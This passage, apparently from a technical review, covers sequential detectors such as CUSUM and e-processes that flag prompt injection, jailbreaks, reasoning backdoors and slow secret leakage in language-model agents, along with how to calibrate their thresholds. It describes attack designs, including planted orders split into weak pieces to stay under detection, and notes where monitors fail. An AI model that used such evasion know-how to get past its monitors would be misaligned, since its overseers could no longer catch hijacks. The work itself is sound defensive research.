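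A recurrent probe is worth using when it reads every token, the meaning of a reading depends on what came earlier, and the builder has many examples with the harmful stretches marked. Alfano and colleagues found that the minGRU and the stateless probe performed about equally with 10,000 labelled chunks, and that the minGRU gained more from additional data. *ROM* (2026), a detector for the moment when a model's reasoning stops being useful, uses a recurrent design because probes on single tokens can be noisy near the transition. Recurrence can also help when a hijack ends, because a trained gate can clear the memory as soon as the model refuses the planted order, whereas a large CUSUM total takes many harmless readings to come down.

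*Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the classical CUSUM test on a finished series is a special case of a simple neural network, so a network of that form does at least as well if it has enough training data. Few builders have enough labelled hijacks for that guarantee to be much use, and the data would also have to resemble future attacks.

A builder who trains a recurrent probe should first try a plain threshold on its output. The probe's logit at each token already reflects the evidence from earlier tokens, so feeding it to CUSUM counts that evidence repeatedly. In Itkin's comparison at an ARL0 of 100, adding CUSUM shortened the delay but caught fewer onsets. When a hijack is immediate, either design gets only one or two useful readings, so detection depends on the quality of the score on those readings.

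## What adding up evidence over time has achieved in published detectors

Detection depends heavily on the score, so a test of whether adding up scores helps should compare the same score with and without accumulation, at the same false-positive rate. Few studies do exactly this. Five recent detectors accumulate evidence of attacks on language models, but only one computes its scores from activations. It detects jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

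### Entropy from token to token

The cleanest comparison uses output probabilities. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents CPD Online, a detector for jailbreaks that end in an optimised suffix. The attacker writes a harmful request, and a program searches for text to append that makes the model comply. Some of these programs also keep the suffix fluent so that it doesn't stand out as gibberish.

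At each token of the user's message, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain the model is. CPD Online takes its baseline from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message. It computes the median entropy there and a robust estimate of the spread, and converts each entropy in the user's message to

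Z_t = (H_t − median) / spread.

It then runs CUSUM on Z_t with a slack of zero.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CUSUM with 1,012 suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as the fluent attacks, so the model predicted both kinds of text about equally well on average. On LLaMA-2-7B, using CUSUM instead of the highest single-token score raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.878 when the score was entropy, and from 0.783 to 0.918 when it was each token's negative log-probability.

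Averaging over a fixed window of tokens hardly helped. With negative log-probabilities, the best window length gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.737, compared with 0.734 for single tokens and 0.874 for CUSUM. A fixed window often spans the start of the suffix and mixes harmless tokens with hostile ones, whereas CUSUM's starting point effectively adapts to the data.

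This is good evidence that adding up scores can help when an attack raises many of them slightly, but the detector is far from usable alone. At the threshold with the best F1 (0.82), about 20% of its alarms on LLaMA-2-7B were on harmless prompts. These figures imply that it caught roughly 85% of attacks and flagged roughly 22% of harmless prompts.

The advantage also disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested on an attack family they had left out when setting the threshold. CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 of the best perplexity windows. They leave indirect injection to future work. An ordinary sentence planted in an email may not raise the entropy, because nobody had to optimise it.

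### Probability shifts during reasoning

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses output probabilities, but it monitors the model's reasoning. It is designed to detect inference-time backdoors, in which an attacker puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt to make the model answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears. In one such attack, an odd phrase in a maths question makes the model multiply its answer by 2.1.

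For each reasoning token r_t, the score compares two probabilities from the same model:

s_t = log P(r_t | input, earlier reasoning) − log P(r_t | earlier reasoning).

A high score means the token is likely only because of something in the input. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, but it doesn't compare hijacked with clean reasoning. Harmless reasoning also becomes more probable once the model has read the question, so STAR subtracts a substantial slack of 2 from each score. It ignores the first ten tokens and raises an alarm when the CUSUM total exceeds 8.5. It computes the scores after the model has finished, with one extra pass over the reasoning.

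Park and colleagues replaced CUSUM with the individual scores. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate when the trigger is a short string of symbols.

| Task | Llama-3 8B, single scores | Llama-3 8B, CUSUM | Qwen3 8B, single scores | Qwen3 8B, CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.6% | 100% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Maths problems (ASDiv) | 70.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
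| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 88.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Joining the last letters of words (Letter) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because the false-positive rate is fixed, these differences fairly measure what CUSUM adds. CUSUM was essential for commonsense questions and made no difference to the letter task. There, the backdoor makes the model reverse its answer, and the tokens that reverse it are presumably each improbable enough to reveal the attack on their own.

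Accumulation can also preserve errors. When Park and colleagues included the first ten tokens, the AUROC for Llama-3 on the letter task fell from 0.9998 to 0.07, so harmless answers nearly always scored higher than attacks. The probability computed without the input is unreliable at the start, when there is little earlier reasoning to use. A builder who accumulates activation scores should check whether the first tokens after a tool output or a turn marker also have unusual scores.

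### Risk from turn to turn

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accumulates scores from activations to detect jailbreaks in which the user approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns. Before the model answers each turn, the detector takes the 3,584-number activation at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and reduces it to 69 numbers, five of which measure the activation along directions associated with refusing requests. A small network turns these 69 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1. At each turn, CUSUM adds the log-odds of this risk, minus the average log-odds in harmless conversations, to a running total.

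SafeDream can also raise an alarm early. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates eight continuations with an attacking user and eight with a harmless user, each three turns long. If the totals in the two groups differ enough, the detector raises the alarm.

The main test used about 30,000 attack conversations from a collection called XGuard-Train, with an average of about five turns, and harmless conversations that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. The full detector had an AUROC of 0.908. Yan and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

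| Version | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Average warning before the first harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full detector | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

CUSUM reduced false alarms, but the detector also caught fewer attacks and caught them later. Raising the threshold on the single-turn risk would have the same three effects. The comparison doesn't show that CUSUM did better than a stricter threshold, because the versions with and without CUSUM ran at different false-positive rates.

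The last row is also odd because it shows more false alarms without the simulations. The simulations can only add alarms to those that CUSUM raises, so switching them off in a finished detector could not increase false alarms. The versions presumably also differ in their training or thresholds, which makes it harder to attribute the other differences to CUSUM.

Yan and colleagues provide better evidence that history matters in these conversations. When they shuffled the turns, the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that processed each turn independently scored 0.517. Their detector used a trained Transformer to track history, though, so the result supports using memory in general more than it supports a running sum. Kulkarni's path features, which include cumulative drift, also suggest that history matters.

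### A slack set too low for long streams

CPD Online and SafeDream both set the slack at the centre of the harmless scores instead of halfway between the harmless and hijacked scores, so harmless scores don't reliably bring the running total back to zero.

Setting the slack to zero greatly delays detection in a long stream. Suppose a hijack raises the mean of independent, normally distributed scores by one standard deviation, and the operator wants an ARL0 of 10,000 readings. By Siegmund's approximation, a slack of 0.5 requires a threshold of about 7.4 and gives a mean delay of 15 readings. A slack of zero requires a threshold of about 99 and gives a mean delay of about 100. The difference may hardly be noticeable in a five-turn conversation, but it would be serious for an agent that produces thousands of readings.

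CPD Online nevertheless worked better with an even lower slack. Changing it from 0 to −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, with the largest gain on Vicuna-7B, from 0.77 to 0.85. A slack of +0.5 made every model's result worse or left it unchanged. A negative slack may work better because ordinary user text has lower entropy than the system prompt, which would put the harmless average below zero already. Prompt length could also explain the improvement, because the attack prompts contain an extra suffix and, with a negative slack, every additional token tends to raise the total. Matching attack and harmless prompts on perplexity doesn't rule this out. A builder who finds that a negative slack works best should therefore check whether the detector is measuring prompt length.

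### What "amplify, don't create" means

*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tests accumulation on prompt injection in agents, using scores computed from text. Two classifiers score each event, such as a user message or tool output, between 0 and 1, and the event gets the higher score. An event that scores 0.50 or more triggers an alarm by itself. The accumulating detector subtracts the median score of harmless events (0.43 to 0.45) from each event's score, applies CUSUM to the differences, and records the highest value it reaches during the run.

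Corll first tested attacks with at least one conspicuous event, using nine attacked runs and 40 harmless ones. CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.858, and using each run's highest single score gave 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.033 to 0.100, so this test doesn't establish that either is better. Corll also reports that combining scores over a run beats scoring events separately, which had an AUROC of 0.766. But that compares classifying runs with classifying events, and using the highest score achieves two thirds of CUSUM's gain over scoring events separately, without adding up any evidence.

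Adding up evidence over time should help more when the attacker splits the order into several weak ones. To create such attacks, Corll had a language model write four planted orders per run and revise them until a separate detector gave each a low score. The orders told a coding agent, for example, to push its code to the attacker's server. Corll then compared how much the planted text raised the CUSUM total with how much the same number of harmless insertions raised it.

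The increase in the CUSUM total separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUROC of 0.708, while the increase in the highest single score had an AUROC of 0.417, a little worse than guessing. One would expect this pattern if weak evidence had added up. However, only four attacks, from three different tasks, met the conditions for the comparison, and two of the six harmless insertions raised the total more than two of the attacks did. Running more models on the same three tasks wouldn't fix this, because those runs wouldn't be independent.

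The method then failed on attacks that involved files and downloads. All three qualifying attacks added zero to the total, and the AUROC was 0.167. The text classifiers gave nearly every action a score of about 0.42, whether or not it served the attacker. Corll tried slacks from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none at which the attacks accumulated more than the harmless insertions.

Both results follow from how the total is computed. A planted order with score s changes the total by s − k, where k is the slack. With k = 0.45, four orders that score 0.48 add 0.12 in total, although ordinary events between them may cancel some of it. Even forty orders that score 0.44 add nothing. An order that scores 0.50 or more triggers an alarm by itself. Accumulation can therefore help only with scores between about 0.45 and 0.50, and in the coding runs only a quarter of the planted orders in the qualifying attacks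 scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

Adding up readings amplifies a difference that the score already contains. Suppose hijacked scores average d standard deviations above harmless ones. After n independent readings, the sums are d√n standard deviations apart. If d is 0.5, sixteen readings increase the separation to 2, which is enough to be useful. If d is zero, the separation stays zero however many readings the detector adds, and the builder needs a better score. If harmless readings score higher than hijacked ones, as some did in Corll's file tasks, adding them up makes the detector worse.

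The best way to combine scores also depends on how the signal is spread across steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares ways to combine activation scores from the steps of a run, though to detect failures rather than attacks. Using the highest step score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets, and averaging the three highest scores did significantly better on three. Pooling scores helped with arithmetic, where a wrong answer mildly disturbed several steps. The highest score held up on agent tasks, where the signal was concentrated in a single step in which the agent gave up. A hijack that consists of one harmful call is probably more like the agent tasks.

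Averaging over a whole run can also let many harmless steps dilute a few suspicious ones. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which presents a text-based formula for attacks spread over several turns, similarly argues for accumulating instead of averaging, because more evidence should produce a higher score.

### A running budget for leaked secrets

An injection can also make an agent reveal a password a few characters at a time. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, track this with a leakage budget of 10 bits. After each answer, a small trained network compares the text with the real secret and 16 decoys, and estimates how many bits of the secret the answer revealed. The detector adds up these estimates over the conversation. It removes suspicious text when the total reaches 9 bits and blocks the answer when it reaches 10.

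Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The budget caught 90% of them, at turn 9 on average, without blocking anything harmless. LlamaGuard, a general safety classifier, caught 12% when applied to each turn separately, and a detector that checked for planted fake passwords caught 6%.

This shows that the budget can catch slow leaks, but not how much adding up the leakage estimates helps. The budget's score comes from comparing each answer with the secret, which LlamaGuard isn't given. A fair test would also have applied a threshold to the highest single-turn leakage estimate.

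The design has a built-in minimum delay. With 16 decoys, the estimate for one answer can't exceed log₂(17), or about 4.1 bits, so the budget can't run out before the third turn even if the first answer contains the whole password. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors for sudden leaks. Most of the attacks that the budget missed leaked early and ended before the total was high enough. The budget also has no slack or reset, so a long harmless session could exhaust it if the answers scored slightly above zero on average.

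The same work has a separate activation detector, which takes a single reading before the model answers. It had an AUROC of 0.998 on single-turn prompts with Qwen-7B. Its score never enters the running budget, so the study doesn't test adding up activation scores over time.

### The test that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested CUSUM or an SPRT on residual-stream readings from an agent under indirect prompt injection. Researchers have tested the parts separately:

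- Single activation readings under injection. Zhu and colleagues tested probes on these at the tool input.
- CUSUM on activation scores. Yan and colleagues used it for multi-turn jailbreaks.
- CUSUM on injections in agents. Corll used scores computed from text.
- The course of the activation signal through a planted instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues followed it word by word, but did not run a sequential test on it.
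- The respective contributions of the score and the sum. Itkin found that a better score accounted for most of the gain in speed, but for hallucinations.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo would carry out an injection. The monitor took a single reading, at the agent's first request after it had read the injected tool result. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injection at least once in ten attempts. It isn't clear from single readings whether accumulating scores over tokens would separate these cases better or whether the highest-scoring harmless cases would accumulate just as fast.

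The closest work on live activation monitoring concerns a different threat. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) monitored groups of agents that discuss a decision over several rounds while some secretly cooperate. Their alarm combines activation scores across agents, and it caught 93% of collusion attempts in the round when the instruction to collude arrived, at a 1% false-alarm rate. But they found that it mostly detected which agents had received the instruction. Adding up such scores for an email assistant would strengthen the evidence that the assistant had read a planted order, but would not show that it had adopted the order.

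A direct test of whether adding up evidence helps would need only one probe and one set of agent runs. It would compare the latest score, the highest score so far and CUSUM, with thresholds set to give each the same number of false alarms per task. Only alarms before the harmful call would count. Because most hijacks are immediate, the probe should score the tokens of tool outputs and reasoning as well as giving one score per action.

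| Condition | Effect of accumulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many tokens score slightly high | Helped: AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.878 | Alshaalan and Rodrigues; output probabilities, jailbreaks |
| The attack family is new | No advantage over perplexity windows | Alshaalan and Rodrigues; output probabilities, jailbreaks |
| No single reasoning token stands out | Helped: detection rose from 0.6% to 100% on commonsense questions with Llama-3 | Park and colleagues; output probabilities, backdoors |
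| Single reasoning tokens already reveal the attack | No difference | Park and colleagues; output probabilities, backdoors |
| A conversation has only a few turns | Fewer false alarms, but fewer and later detections; not compared at equal false-positive rates | Yan and colleagues; activations, jailbreaks |
| One event is conspicuous | No clear difference from the highest score | Corll; text, injection |
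| Several planted orders score just above the slack | Probably helped, but on only four attacks | Corll; text, injection |
| Planted orders score no higher than harmless events | Failed at every slack tried | Corll; text, injection |
| A secret leaks slowly over many turns | Caught 90%, but the comparison detectors used different scores | Chauhan and Revankar; text, injection |
| The leak ends after a few turns | Often missed | Chauhan and Revankar; text, injection |
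| An agent reads a planted order, and the detector adds up residual-stream scores | Unknown | No direct test |

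## Setting the alarm threshold

The ARL0 is measured in readings, but the people who run an assistant want to know how many sessions the detector interrupts each day and how many of those interruptions were justified. A session is one run of the assistant, from the user's request to its final answer.

An operator should choose the threshold based on how many false alarms the service can tolerate. Researchers often choose it for other purposes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, for example, tuned theirs to maximise F1, and their false-positive rate on LLaMA-2-7B was roughly 22%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would get about 2,200 false alarms daily.

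### From run length to alarms per day

Suppose the detector reads every token, a session has 5,000 readings and the ARL0 is 100,000. Because the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential, the share of clean sessions with a false alarm is

1 − e^(−5,000/100,000) ≈ 4.9%.

Suppose also that the service handles 10,000 sessions a day, that attackers hijack 10 of them, and that the detector catches 8. The 9,990 clean sessions produce about 487 false alarms. Only 8 of the roughly 495 alarms come from hijacked sessions, a precision of 1.6%.

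To reach a precision of 50%, the detector can raise only 8 false alarms a day, or one in about 1,250 clean sessions. Solving the same equation for the ARL0 gives about 6.2 million readings, 62 times the original figure. If the score is a true log-likelihood ratio, the ARL0 grows in proportion to e^b, so the threshold b has to rise by ln(62), or about 4.1 nats (the unit of evidence with natural logarithms). If each hijacked reading adds 0.5 nats on average, the alarm comes about 8 readings later.

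The table applies Siegmund's approximation to the earlier example, in which a hijack raises the mean of normally distributed scores from 0 to 1.

| ARL0 | Threshold (nats) | Clean sessions with an alarm | False alarms per day | Precision | Mean delay (readings) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 9.7 | 4.9% | 487 | 1.6% | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 12.0 | 0.50% | 50 | 14% | 24.2 |
| 6.2 million | 13.8 | 0.08% | 8 | 50% | 27.9 |

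Waiting eight more tokens, or a few words of text, is worth it to remove 98% of the false alarms. But if the detector takes only one reading per tool call, most hijacks would have done their damage long before eight more readings. A weaker score also lengthens the delay. At 0.1 nats per reading, the same 4.1 nats would take 41 readings. The table also holds only if the detector still catches eight hijacks a day at the higher thresholds, which only a test at a realistic attack rate can confirm.

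### Choosing the threshold from harmless sessions

Factories separate setting up a control chart from using it. In Phase I, engineers collect a reference sample while the process is running well, and use it to estimate the baseline and the limits. In Phase II they freeze those numbers and monitor new output. For the email assistant, the setup could go as follows:

1. Collect harmless sessions from the assistant's real work and divide them into three sets, keeping all of one user's sessions in the same set.
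2. Use the first set to estimate the baseline, meaning the mean and spread of harmless scores, and choose the slack.
3. Run the whole detector on the second set with its alarms switched off, and record the highest value that the CUSUM total reaches in each session.
4. Sort these maxima and put the threshold near the top, so that only the tolerated share of sessions would exceed it.
5. Freeze everything and run the detector on the third set, to confirm the false-alarm rate on sessions that played no part in the choices above.

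The maximum is the right number to record because a session sets off an alarm exactly when its highest total passes the threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use this fact to calibrate monitors that predict whether an agent will fail at its task. Their rule for the fourth step has two settings: α, the share of clean sessions that may set off an alarm, and δ, the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a higher share. With n maxima in ascending order, the threshold is the k-th of them, where k is the smallest number for which

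P( Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ.

With 10,000 sessions, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, k is 9,996, so the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum. The rule works for any score and any way of adding up scores, as long as the sessions are independent and resemble future ones.

Because the threshold is so close to the highest maxima, one unnoticed hijack among the supposedly harmless sessions could raise it. The builder should inspect the sessions with the highest maxima and remove any that contain planted text, but keep those that are harmless but odd, because such sessions cause false alarms.

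A further problem is that the baseline is estimated. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the usual formulas treat the baseline as known, whereas engineers estimate it from one sample, and the chart's performance depends on which sample they drew. Small errors in the estimate matter a great deal at a high ARL0. For the chart in the first row of the table, if the true harmless mean is a tenth of a standard deviation above the estimate, the ARL0 falls from 100,000 to about 18,000, and 24% of clean sessions set off an alarm. If the true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation below the estimate, the ARL0 rises to about 600,000. The average of these two ARL0s is three times the target, yet a builder in the first case gets five times as many false alarms as planned. A high average ARL0 over possible samples therefore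 doesn't guarantee that a chart built from one sample will meet the target.

The five steps avoid most of this problem because the maxima come from the same estimated baseline that the detector will use, so the threshold adjusts to any error in that baseline. A builder who has to calculate the threshold from a formula can use the method in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011). It simulates many reference samples from the estimated distribution, measures how much the required threshold varies between them, and adds a margin so that the chart achieves its intended run length in, say, 90% of applications. For an agent, each simulated sample should consist of whole sessions, since the readings within a session depend on one another.

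### How much harmless data a low rate needs

If 0.1% of clean sessions set off an alarm, the chance of no alarms in n clean sessions is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So if a detector raises no alarms in 3,000 fresh clean sessions, its builder can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. A single alarm would raise that bound to 0.16%.

The same arithmetic determines how many sessions a builder needs to set the threshold in the first place:

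n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With fewer sessions than this minimum, Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure sets the threshold to infinity, and the detector never raises an alarm. For the 0.08% rate that gave 50% precision, the minimum is about 3,740 sessions to set the threshold and another 3,740 to confirm it.

These numbers count sessions. In the example, 3,000 sessions contain 15 million readings, but the readings in each session share a user, a task and a set of documents, so the sample amounts to far fewer than 15 million independent trials. Sessions from the same user also tend to be alike, so 3,000 sessions from 30 users provide much less information than 3,000 sessions from 3,000 users.

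More data than the minimum makes the detector faster. With only 2,995 sessions, the threshold has to be the highest of the session maxima, and the false-alarm rate then averages about 0.03%, a third of what the operator was willing to accept. On average, this threshold is higher than the accepted rate requires, which delays detection. With 10,000 sessions, the threshold can be lower, and the false-alarm rate averages about 0.05%.

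Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with a cheaper one, conformal risk control. If a of n clean calibration sessions would set off an alarm at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For α = 0.1%, 999 calibration sessions are enough, but the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 999 session maxima, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% for about 37% of calibration sets. A company that calibrates one detector and deploys it for months would do better to collect 3,000 sessions.

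A detector that is allowed to interrupt only one session in a thousand can't rely on the much smaller sample size recommended for a manufacturing chart. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements for a firm guarantee, but its chart has a target run length of only 30 inspections and assumes normally distributed data.

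### Why textbook tables don't fit agents

The traditional shortcut, described in the documentation for SAS statistical software, is to look up the slack and threshold in published tables of average run lengths. The standard tables assume independent readings, a single known distribution and a stream that runs uninterrupted until the alarm, none of which holds for an agent's sessions.

Correlation between the scores of neighbouring tokens increases false alarms the most. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further token, random swings in the running total have three times the variance they would have with independent scores. A threshold of 9.7 gives an ARL0 of 100,000 tokens when scores are independent, but only a few hundred with this correlation. Nearly every session of 5,000 tokens would then set off a false alarm.

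Thresholds set from session maxima already account for correlation between scores, because the recorded totals include its effect. A builder can also reduce the correlation by averaging the scores over separate blocks of, say, 50 tokens and running CUSUM on the averages. If the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts, their averages are nearly independent, but the alarm has to wait for the end of a block. Overlapping blocks share tokens, so their averages stay correlated. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) uses 64-token windows that overlap by half, and for that reason presents its threshold as an empirical setting with no theoretical guarantee.

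Their study also shows how much a threshold can depend on the task. Their monitor checks a small model for unproductive reasoning as it solves maths problems. On one benchmark, MATH-500, a threshold of 11.43 set off alarms in 3 of 62 development runs. On a harder one, Omni-MATH, they had to recalibrate the monitor and raise the threshold to 47.69 to get a similar rate, 14 of 299. (With only 62 runs, the true rate on MATH-500 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.) Thresholds could differ even more between tasks less alike than two sets of maths problems, such as writing summaries, making bookings and editing spreadsheets.

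The natural remedy is a separate baseline for each kind of task. The detector subtracts the mean harmless score for that kind of task from each score, then divides by the spread of those harmless scores. Ettifouri and colleagues do something similar for position, comparing each window only with reference windows from the same part of a run. Separate thresholds would require much more data, since each kind of task would need its own 3,000 sessions. A reasonable compromise is to use separate baselines with one shared threshold and check the false-alarm rate for each kind of task. The detector should identify the task from the user's request alone, so that an attacker's text can't influence which baseline applies.

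The ARL0 also doesn't account for resets between sessions. An ARL0 of 100,000 readings applies to a stream that runs until it sets off an alarm, but a session ends after 5,000 readings and the next one starts with a total of zero. Itkin estimated the ARL0 by joining clean answers into one long stream, so that short answers wouldn't cap the run lengths. This works well for comparing detectors, but in deployment the total would reset between sessions. In very short sessions, the exponential formula also predicts too many false alarms, because the total needs time to climb from zero.

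Software can handle such details when it can simulate the harmless stream. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package, calibrates a CUSUM threshold on 20,000 simulated streams, and on 100,000 fresh ones the run lengths closely followed the exponential approximation. Nobody can simulate an office worker's email to that standard, so the builder has to measure the false-alarm rate per session directly, using sessions of realistic length and resetting the total wherever the deployed detector will reset it.

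### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Another approach replaces most of this calibration with a mathematical guarantee. It was developed to address the problem of checking data repeatedly. A test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if the researcher checks the data once. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a simulation in which 37.6% of studies with 100 interim looks gave a false positive when they stopped at the first significant result.

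An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. It is like the payoff on a one-unit bet that the stream has changed, at odds that don't favour the gambler if it hasn't. If the gambler reinvests everything at each reading, the wealth is the product of the e-values so far, known as an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α in a harmless stream is at most α. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this bound to deployed models by setting the alarm to go off when the wealth reaches 1/α.

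A likelihood ratio is an e-value, so the SPRT already contains an e-process. Scores that lie between 0 and 1 need no probability model at all. If harmless scores x average at most μ, then

1 + λ(x − μ)

is an e-value for any stake λ between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, a score of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a score of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.9.

A single gambler who starts betting at the first reading may have lost nearly everything by the time a hijack begins. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new gambler with one unit at every reading. The detector monitors either the gamblers' total wealth, which generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, or the wealth of the richest gambler, which generalises CUSUM. If it raises an alarm when the monitored wealth reaches 1/α, the ARL0 is at least 1/α.

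In a harmless stream, no gambler gains on average, so the gamblers' combined wealth at the alarm averages at most the average number who have started. One gambler starts at each reading, so this is also the average number of readings up to the alarm. The combined wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average number of readings must be at least 1/α.

This argument requires only that each e-value average at most 1 given everything before it in the harmless stream, so the readings need not be independent or have a known distribution. For the bounded score, this condition means the expected next score must stay at or below μ whatever the preceding text was. A long table of prices that raises harmless scores for hundreds of tokens could break it.

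In an earlier study, *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri's team first set μ too low. They used 0.15, although scores in healthy outputs averaged 0.23, and the monitor raised alarms on 93% to 95% of all outputs. When they raised μ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy scores, false alarms fell to about 20%, still four times the nominal 5%. A percentile of the pooled scores doesn't bound the average in every context, and their monitor also used a CUSUM-style reset at zero, which Ville's inequality doesn't cover.

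The guarantee also costs delay, for several reasons:

- The threshold is conservative. In the normal example, an e-detector of the CUSUM kind would use ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, where 9.7 is enough. The alarm comes nearly four readings later. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined wealth for this threshold, because it always reaches a given level at least as soon.
- A cautious μ weakens every reading. If hijacked readings score 0.6 and λ is 0.5, each adds 0.17 nats when μ is 0.23 but only 0.10 nats when μ is 0.4.
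- A limit on the chance of any false alarm, ever, is stricter than a limit on the ARL0. In an endless stream, the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

Sessions of limited length avoid the last of these drawbacks. If a session has at most 5,000 readings, the operator can start each gambler with 1/5,000 of a unit, for a total stake of one unit. If the alarm is raised when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm in the session is at most α. For a 5% limit per session, that threshold is 20, which is equivalent to 100,000 when each gambler starts with one unit.

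A builder who has to estimate the likelihood ratios is safer using the betting statistic with a threshold set from session maxima. Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on agents that answer questions from the HotpotQA collection, with a 40% limit on false alarms. A variant of the theoretical threshold gave 41% false alarms and caught 84% of failed runs. The threshold from session maxima gave 31% false alarms and caught 78%. Calibrating the raw score the same way gave 12% false alarms and caught 36%. These results support accumulating evidence over a run, but at a far higher false-alarm rate than an email service could accept.

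Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from it. On maths solutions, a calibrated threshold on single scores caught fewer errors than the betting monitors but flagged them sooner, about halfway through the solution. On a set of harmful answers, using a score trained for individual tokens, single scores also caught the most. The difference in speed may be partly because they averaged the delay over caught errors only, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

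In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored a deployed language model system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Their monitor keeps relearning what distinguishes recent notes from older ones, and bets that the next note will show the same difference. They estimate the harmless average from a calibration set, so the exact ARL0 guarantee is only approached as the set grows. In their tests, 30 notes were enough. The monitor detected a known model update sooner than monitors with a fixed score.

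Each reading in that study is a separate note, and the theory assumes that the notes are independent. In hijack detection, the tokens are not independent, and there is no time to relearn during an attack. The method would suit the slower task of monitoring harmless scores from session to session and signaling when the baseline has drifted enough to require a new Phase I.

The threshold also needs to be recalibrated whenever the model changes. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replaced the model in a question-answering service with a weaker one. When they kept the threshold calibrated on the old model, the share of answer sets that missed the right answer rose to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating with fresh data brought it down to 9.9%. Activations are even more specific to one model than answer scores are, so an old threshold is unlikely to remain valid after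 an update.

### When an alarm should trigger a second check

An alarm can trigger responses other than stopping the session. Schirmer and colleagues mention passing the case to a stronger monitor or a person, and Xie adds options such as falling back to a safer mode or suspending one feature. Whether a second check is better than a block depends on the alarm's precision and on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

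Let p be the precision, B the cost of blocking a harmless session, H the harm from a hijack that goes ahead and K the cost of a check. The check recognises a share r of real hijacks and wrongly confirms a share f of false alarms. Blocking at every alarm costs (1 − p)B per alarm on average. Checking first costs

K + p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)fB.

Suppose the check adds almost no overhead and confirms 90% of hijacks and 2% of false alarms. At the example's precision of 1.6%, checking first does less harm overall than blocking immediately, unless a hijack does more than about 600 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Checking reduces wrongful blocks from 487 a day to about 10, and hijacks stopped from 8 to about 7. At a precision of 50%, the break-even ratio is only about ten, so immediate blocking is the better choice far more often. The better choice can also differ between tool calls in the same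 session, since sending contract files to an outside address can do far more harm than looking up a date.

The calculation assumes that the check finishes before the agent acts, or that the agent waits for it. It also requires f to be measured on sessions that have already set off the alarm. A second probe on the same activations may respond to the same odd formatting as the first and confirm many of its mistakes. Having a monitor read the text, or asking the user whether the files should go to that address, provides more independent evidence.

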